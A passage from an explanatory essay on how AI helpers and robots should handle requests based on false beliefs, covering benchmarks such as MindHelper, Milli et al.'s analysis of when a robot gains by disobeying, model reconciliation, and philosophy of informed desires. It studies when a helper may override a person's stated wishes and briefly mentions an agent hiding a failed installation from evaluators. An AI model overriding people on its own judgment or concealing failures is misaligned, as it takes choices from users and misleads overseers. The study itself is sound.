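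Telling GPT-4o to go through beliefs, desires and intentions before acting raised its share of matched actions from 0.8% to 2.9%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 0.9%. The pattern is the same as in BASIS, but these numbers are so close to zero that they add little. Both commercial models are also well out of date. The results for scenes with dialogue are more useful to anyone building an assistant. The open models improved noticeably in those scenes and sometimes did better than people, apparently because they handle beliefs and goals better when someone states them than when they have to be inferred from movement.

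### Waiting until the mistake matters

A MindPower model is given the whole video before it answers, and by the end of the video somebody always needs help. A real household robot would encounter many false beliefs that make no difference. If David wrongly thinks the apple is on the table but doesn't want to eat it, a robot that interrupted to correct him would be a nuisance.

In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), members of the same group, therefore turned the scenes into a continuous task. The robot watches events and must choose at each moment whether to act or do nothing. It should intervene only when a false belief or an unmet goal prevents the person from finishing what they are doing. For example, if someone moves David's apple to the fridge, the robot should do nothing until David looks for the apple and cannot find it, and then bring it to him.

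Zhang and colleagues measured how often each system intervened at the right time in episodes that called for it, how often it stayed silent throughout episodes that did not, and how often it completed the task.

| System | Intervened when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0% |
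| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |

The silence scores are high mainly because most of the models rarely intervened. OneThinker never did, so it was right whenever nobody needed help. The researchers' combined score counts the two kinds of episode equally, so a robot that never intervened would get 50%. GPT-5.4 got 55%. Zhang and colleagues did not test people on MindHelper, so it isn't clear how often a sensible person would have stepped in at the moment the scoring required.

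MindClaw, in the last row, is Zhang and colleagues' system. It keeps a table with separate entries for where each object is and where each person thinks it is, much like the charts from 2020. After each observation, a controller decides whether to update the table, reason about the person's state of mind, act, or do nothing. MindClaw considers whether someone needs help only when the observations and the table give it a reason to, so it used about half as much text per episode as GPT-5.4.

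Without the table, MindClaw completed no tasks. It usually failed to start an action when one was needed, because it had lost track of who had seen what. This suggests that a separate record of each person's beliefs is important, although removing the table from a system designed around it was likely to do a lot of damage anyway. Even with the table, MindClaw missed nearly two thirds of the occasions when someone needed help.

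MindHelper's rule for intervening suits a person who is acting on their own, but it is less useful when the person asks for something. Once Ana has asked for the left box, her mistake is already keeping her from getting her coffee, so the helper cannot wait to see whether it will matter. Waiting also assumes that a failed attempt does little harm. David loses only a minute looking for his apple, but the man who asked for the petrol would drink it before he discovered his mistake.

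## Whether to follow the words, serve the goal, correct or ask

If a helper saw the swap and then hears Ana ask for the left box, it can hand her that box anyway, bring her the coffee from the right box, tell her what happened, or ask which drink she wants. Even if she is probably mistaken, the choice also depends on how bad the wrong drink would be and how much trouble it is to talk to her.

### The price of a question

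The helper earlier put the probability that Ana wants coffee at 0.86. The right drink scores 1 and the wrong one 0, and telling her about the swap and asking what she wants lowers the score by *c*. We assume for now that her answer shows for certain which drink she wants.

The helper might also be unsure about the swap. Suppose it only glimpsed someone near the boxes and is 80% sure a swap happened. If the boxes were swapped, Ana wants the right-hand box with probability 0.86. If they were not, Ana is right about the boxes and wants the right-hand one only if she misspoke, which has probability 0.05. The overall probability that she wants the right-hand box is 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.70.

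| What the helper does | Certain of the swap | 80% sure of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over the left box, as she asked | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Hands over the right box | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Tells her and asks | 1 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

Asking is best when *c* is below 0.14 in the first case and below 0.30 in the second. Ana's words and habits are the same in both, so the thresholds differ only because of the helper's doubt about its own facts.

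In the second case, someone also has to open a box. If Ana said only "coffee" and the helper guessed where the coffee was, it would be right 80% of the time, and asking would beat guessing only if *c* were below 0.10. A helper that can open the box itself may not need to ask. If it looked first and then acted on its best guess, it would get her the right drink 88% of the time.

She might also misspeak when she answers. If she does so 5% of the time, the same rate as for her request, asking is worth 0.95 − *c*, and the limit on *c* in the first case falls from 0.14 to 0.09.

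The stakes matter more than any of these refinements. If a wrong drink does harm, so that it counts as −*L* instead of 0, and the helper's best guess is right with probability *p*, asking is best when

$$c < (1-p)(1+L)$$

If the wrong drink would make Ana ill and *L* is 9, the limit rises from 0.14 to 1.4, so the helper should ask even if asking is more trouble than the right drink is worth.

Another drawback of bringing the coffee without a word is that Ana still believes it is on the left. She will ask for the left box again tomorrow, perhaps speaking to a helper that did not see the swap. A correction makes the accurate-belief assumption true, at least about the boxes, so whoever hears her next request can take it literally. But correcting every harmless error would be tiresome, so MindHelper's robots are meant to say nothing until a mistake hinders someone.

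### When a robot should disobey

Bringing Ana the coffee means disobeying her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out when a robot does better by disobeying. In its model, a person gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both want the outcome that is best for the person, but only the person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters. The robot has to infer these weights from the orders. The person chooses orders by the softmax rule, so some of them are poor.

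They call the gain from disobedience the autonomy advantage:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{what the robot does}) - R(\text{what the person ordered})\big]$$

When Ana makes her request after a swap that the helper saw, bringing the coffee has an advantage of 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can never do better than the person's own decisions.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person, acting on its average estimate of the weights, never does worse in expectation than an obedient one. Obeying every order is its best policy only if the person never gives a poor one. Random slips tend to cancel out over many orders, so the robot can learn the weights and then recognise slips. In the long run it obeys only the orders that are best for the person. Its advantage over an obedient robot is eventually larger when the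 person slips often, although it learns more slowly because each order gives it less information.

However, the robot's model may be wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots that lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

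A poor model of a person's preferences can lead a robot to disobey. Suppose a robot making coffee assumes that each spoonful of sugar adds the same amount of value for a person, or takes the same amount away. This model fits people who want no sugar or as much as possible. But if someone can have zero, one or two spoonfuls and asks for one, no weight on sugar makes that the single best choice, so the robot will treat the request as a mistake every time.

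A robot can check itself for this fault. Milli and colleagues show that a robot which adopts the weights that best explain the orders so far should obey the first order it receives, unless no weights could make that order best, as with the single spoonful. So the robot can obey every order during a trial period and check how many of them it would have obeyed if each had come first. If it would have disobeyed many of them, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should go on obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this check helped the robots with missing features and did not worsen the others' performance after the trial.

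The check would not catch a false belief like Ana's. If the robot assumes that she knows about the swap, wanting tea explains her request well. Random slips cancel out over many orders, but Ana would keep repeating her mistake. If nobody ever told her about the swap, she would ask for the left box on about 95 days out of 100, and the robot would become almost certain that she likes tea. If she then saw two open cups and asked for the coffee, the robot would treat her request as a slip and bring her the tea, whereas an obedient robot would bring her the coffee.

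### Explaining the disagreement

If the helper tells Ana about the swap, she can reply that she already knew, or that someone has since swapped the boxes back. Researchers in automated planning call this kind of exchange model reconciliation. The machine compares its picture of the world with the person's and explains the difference. Earlier versions needed a full description of what the person believed. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work out the relevant difference from the person's question.

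Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. When it does not offer to do something the user expects, the user can ask why, for example "Why can you not grasp the apple?" The system then looks for the reason in its own records, in this order:

1. The robot does not know that kind of object at all.
2. The robot can do what the user wants, so there is no real disagreement.
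3. The robot knows the object but does not see one at the moment.
4. Something is blocking the action, such as a drawer that the robot believes is already open, or the robot has never learned that action.

The user can accept the explanation or dispute it. If the robot says it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is open, the user can answer "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the robot changes its record. If the dispute is about a missing object, the robot looks for the object in its camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

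Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 simulated conversations, running each three times. Its explanations were right every time when the robot had failed to locate an object, and 79% of the time when something was blocking the action. Many of the errors came from the robot's names for objects. It listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes interpreted as a shopping bag. A short dictionary of such names raised the accuracy to 92%. The system's recovery suggestions were right 78% of the time. A model given only the camera image did considerably worse at all of this.

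These figures average ratings from one of the researchers and from the language model that produced the answers, though the two raters agreed closely. The researchers operated the real robot themselves and have not yet tested whether explanations help its intended users.

The system also trusts what the user says about the world, which would not always suit Ana's helper. If the user says that the microwave is open, the robot records it as open. This is sensible when the user is looking at the microwave and a camera is the likely source of the error. But if the user were mistaken, the robot would replace a true belief with a false one. If Ana's helper told her about the swap and she replied, "No, the coffee's on the left," it would have to consider which of them had the better view.

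A correction can also come with an offer. *When Robots Say No* (2025) shows people a scene where a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot may lift the crate anyway, explain that it is worried about safety, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. In the last case, the robot tells the supervisor what is wrong and still serves the supervisor's goal. Pollack thought a useful answer to a faulty plan should do both. For Ana, the equivalent is "Someone swapped them, so the coffee's on the right now. Shall I bring you that one?"

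### What the person would want if they knew

A helper that departs from Ana's words needs a reason to act on what she would have asked for instead of what she did ask for. Yudkowsky (2004) discusses a very similar case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal about what goal to give a superintelligent AI. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows that it is in box B. The friend could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, or let him make his own mistake so that he takes more care next time. The friend could even quietly move the diamond into box A. Yudkowsky does not think simply handing over box A would count as helping Fred.

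Ana's helper could use the same trick by swapping the boxes back before handing her the left one. She would get both the box she asked for and the drink she wanted, and would never find out that the boxes had been swapped.

Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The distance between the two is short if Fred would readily agree once someone explained, and longer if it would take years of education to persuade him. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should act on the friend's volition only when this distance is short, because people are bad at predicting what someone would want and too fond of interfering for the other person's own good. He thinks they should accept Fred's decision if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

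Yudkowsky does not apply this rule to a very powerful AI. Suppose a genie explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous, but grants it when he angrily insists. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him. He would still make the AI cautious. It would need much stronger grounds to do something people could not understand than to prevent something they would predictably regret, and if their wishes were too confused to interpret, it would stop and call a programmer. The same asymmetry makes sense for the barman, who needs less evidence to withhold the petrol than to pour a drink nobody ordered.

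A philosophical theory of what is good for people gives informed wishes a similar authority. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, which includes his 1986 paper "Moral Realism", Railton (2003) imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete knowledge of himself and his situation, along with perfect reasoning and imagination. Roughly, something is good for A if A+ would want himself to want it were he back in A's position. The reference to A's position matters because A+ doesn't need a guidebook, but would want the ignorant A to have one.

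In Railton's example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without realising it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows this, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton does not infer that other people should decide what Lonnie drinks. He expects people ordinarily to be better judges of their own interests than third parties, partly because they learn from what happens to them. Lonnie eventually acquires a taste for clear drinks by trying them and feeling better, without ever learning why they work.

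### Objections to informed wishes

The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should correct them. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If a person's desires determine what is good for them, a corrected desire seems to have nothing to be more accurate about. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the correction gives the person an accurate picture of the option. A desire that rests on a false picture is for the option as the person imagines it rather than as it is. Sobel compares this to cleansing someone's palate before asking which ice cream they like best, which helps them taste the ice cream without presupposing which flavour they should prefer.

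This is a good reply, and it applies easily to the man in the bar, who was never attracted to petrol. But information can change a person as well as show them better means. Norlin (1995) reviews an argument of this kind by the philosopher Connie Rosati. Suppose a woman's blunt criticism hurts her friends. To understand fully how it hurts them, her informed self would have to feel empathy that she may lack. The informed self might then want things for her that she does not care about, and it is not obvious why she should defer to it. Norlin compares the woman to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary version of herself who loves it recommends the pie.

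Rosati also doubts that one advisor could appreciate every life a person might lead. An advisor who felt the full appeal of both a sympathetic life and a stubbornly insensitive one might have no settled character left with which to prefer either. Sobel had earlier raised a related difficulty, that a person who has experienced many first kisses can no longer know what one would be like for somebody who has never kissed anyone. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an advisor is puzzling, but not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments affect only theories that require full information, not those based on what a person would want given the facts she can take in.

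Some preferences also have beliefs built into them. In an example from Sobel, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Her picture of the marriage is part of what she wants. Ana's helper can bring a different box, but if a friend convinced this woman that her picture was false, her wish might disappear without leaving another that the friend could satisfy instead.

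In other cases the belief is contested rather than false. Yudkowsky's Fred comes from an imaginary people who hope to become celestial beings of pure energy. Yudkowsky treats this hope as a myth that Fred will outgrow. Real people make requests based on religious convictions, or on views about diet and medicine that others reject. A helper that treated each of these as a swapped box would replace their opinions with its own. It might also be wrong, and disagreement from many thoughtful people is some evidence that it is.

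Even without such disputes, there is more than one way to improve on a person's present wishes. *On the limits of idealized values* mentions giving them all the relevant information, letting them imagine it vividly, and letting different perspectives argue or vote. These procedures might well give different answers, so whoever chose the procedure would partly determine the result.

A helper can avoid most of these difficulties by correcting as little as possible. To interpret Ana's request, it only has to imagine that she knows about the swap, with her tastes and everything else unchanged. Fred and the man in the bar each need only one fact, about a diamond and a bottle respectively. But anyone advising the woman about her marriage would have to predict how she would feel about a life she has never lived, which is a poor basis for acting without her agreement.

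### Explaining away a real preference

A learner that can freely attribute false beliefs can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real preference. For example, a learner that rules out anyone liking tea can always conclude that a tea drinker has mixed up the boxes.

Suppose Ana does want tea and knows about the swap. She asks for the left box and adds "I know they've been swapped, and I'd like tea". Each of her statements is accurate 95% of the time, as before, and the helper starts with a 90% chance that she missed the swap. If it also starts out thinking coffee and tea equally likely, it ends up 97% sure that she wants tea. If it starts out 99% sure that she wants coffee, it ends up giving tea only a 27% chance, so it brings her coffee, having decided that she was wrong about the boxes and misspoke twice. If it starts out certain that she doesn't want tea, nothing she says can change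 its mind.

A strong prior that the speaker is mistaken is right in the petrol case but riskier when a taste is merely uncommon. Suppose that 60 travellers ask for the slow train, 50 because they misread the timetable and 10 because they like the scenery. A ticket clerk who gave them all fast-train tickets would be right 83% of the time, but the 10 who like the scenery would get the wrong ticket every time they travelled. Asking all 60 would be worthwhile if the burden of each question were less than a sixth of the value of the right ticket.

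A learner can also misjudge which wishes are instrumental. In *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, an online discussion of examples like Fred's, one participant objects that people may not know which of their values are means to something else. They might have come to value blue boxes because their ancestors could always exchange one for food. Another replies that working out an informed wish is meant to untangle such values. But a learner that untangled them too readily would take away a box that someone had come to love for its own sake and give them food instead.

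### Signs of a mistake

To avoid dismissing real preferences, a helper needs evidence of the mistake besides its own surprise at the request. The best evidence is often a known gap in what the speaker saw, such as Ana's absence during the swap. This evidence is available before the helper acts, and it does not depend on what the helper thinks people ought to want. Lewis's version of charity relies on the same kind of evidence. A known gap can still mislead the helper if Ana heard about the swap from somebody else, or if the helper missed a second swap. The gap may also be irrelevant to the request, as it would be if Ana wanted the left box because it is prettier.

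A stated reason, such as "because I want coffee", is also good evidence, but people do not always know or give their real reasons. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred would probably still want to kill Steve even if someone proved to him that Steve was harmless. Reasons can also be incomplete. Lonnie might say he wants milk for his stomach and leave out that he is homesick. People seldom explain an ordinary preference, so the lack of a stated reason is weak evidence of a mistake.

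If the helper hands Ana the left box and she exclaims "This is tea!", she was evidently wrong about what was in it. Her surprise is better evidence of a false belief than disappointment would be, because someone who wanted tea might also be disappointed by a bad cup. Sobel describes a view, due to Donald Hubin, on which disappointment is only a signal that the person never really wanted what they got. But this signal can fail. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. They will regret either choice, so their regret does not show that they were misinformed when they made it.

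The absence of a reaction doesn't prove much either. Lonnie feels worse after drinking the milk, but he does not connect the two and keeps craving something familiar. The evaluators who never discover that an agent hid a failed installation are not surprised by it. To observe surprise, a helper must either let the mistake happen, which is acceptable with tea but not with petrol, or first show the person a simulation of the result, as in RLHS.

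Persistence after correction comes closest to Hume's test. The helper tells Ana about the swap, and she asks for the left box again. If she certainly believed the helper, and her slips are independent of one another, the probability that she wants tea rises from 14% to 76%. But if there is a 30% chance that she doesn't believe the helper when she didn't already know about the swap, the probability of tea is only 31%, and coffee is still the better guess. A coffee drinker who thinks the helper is wrong will repeat her request just as firmly as a tea drinker. The helper therefore needs to find out whether Ana accepts the correction, and "Yes, I know, I'd still like the left one" is much more informative than the repeated request alone.

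Some wishes persist after the person accepts the correction. Railton allows that someone may still have a desire after becoming vividly convinced that it is not good for them. Lonnie could believe everything a doctor told him about milk and still want a glass. Yudkowsky's Fred, by contrast, could persist because he is muddled. He might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and yet be bewildered to find box A empty. His persistence would show that he is stubborn, not that he wants an empty box.

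A speaker who gives way can also mislead the helper. If Ana changes her request after the helper speaks, she may have learned something, or she may have decided that a confident machine isn't worth arguing with. A helper that took every such change as proof of a mistake would become more certain of its diagnoses as it wore people down. It can reduce this risk by telling her the fact without suggesting a choice. For example, it can say "Someone swapped the boxes while you were out" rather than "You don't want that one", which leaves her free to ask for the left box if she wants tea.
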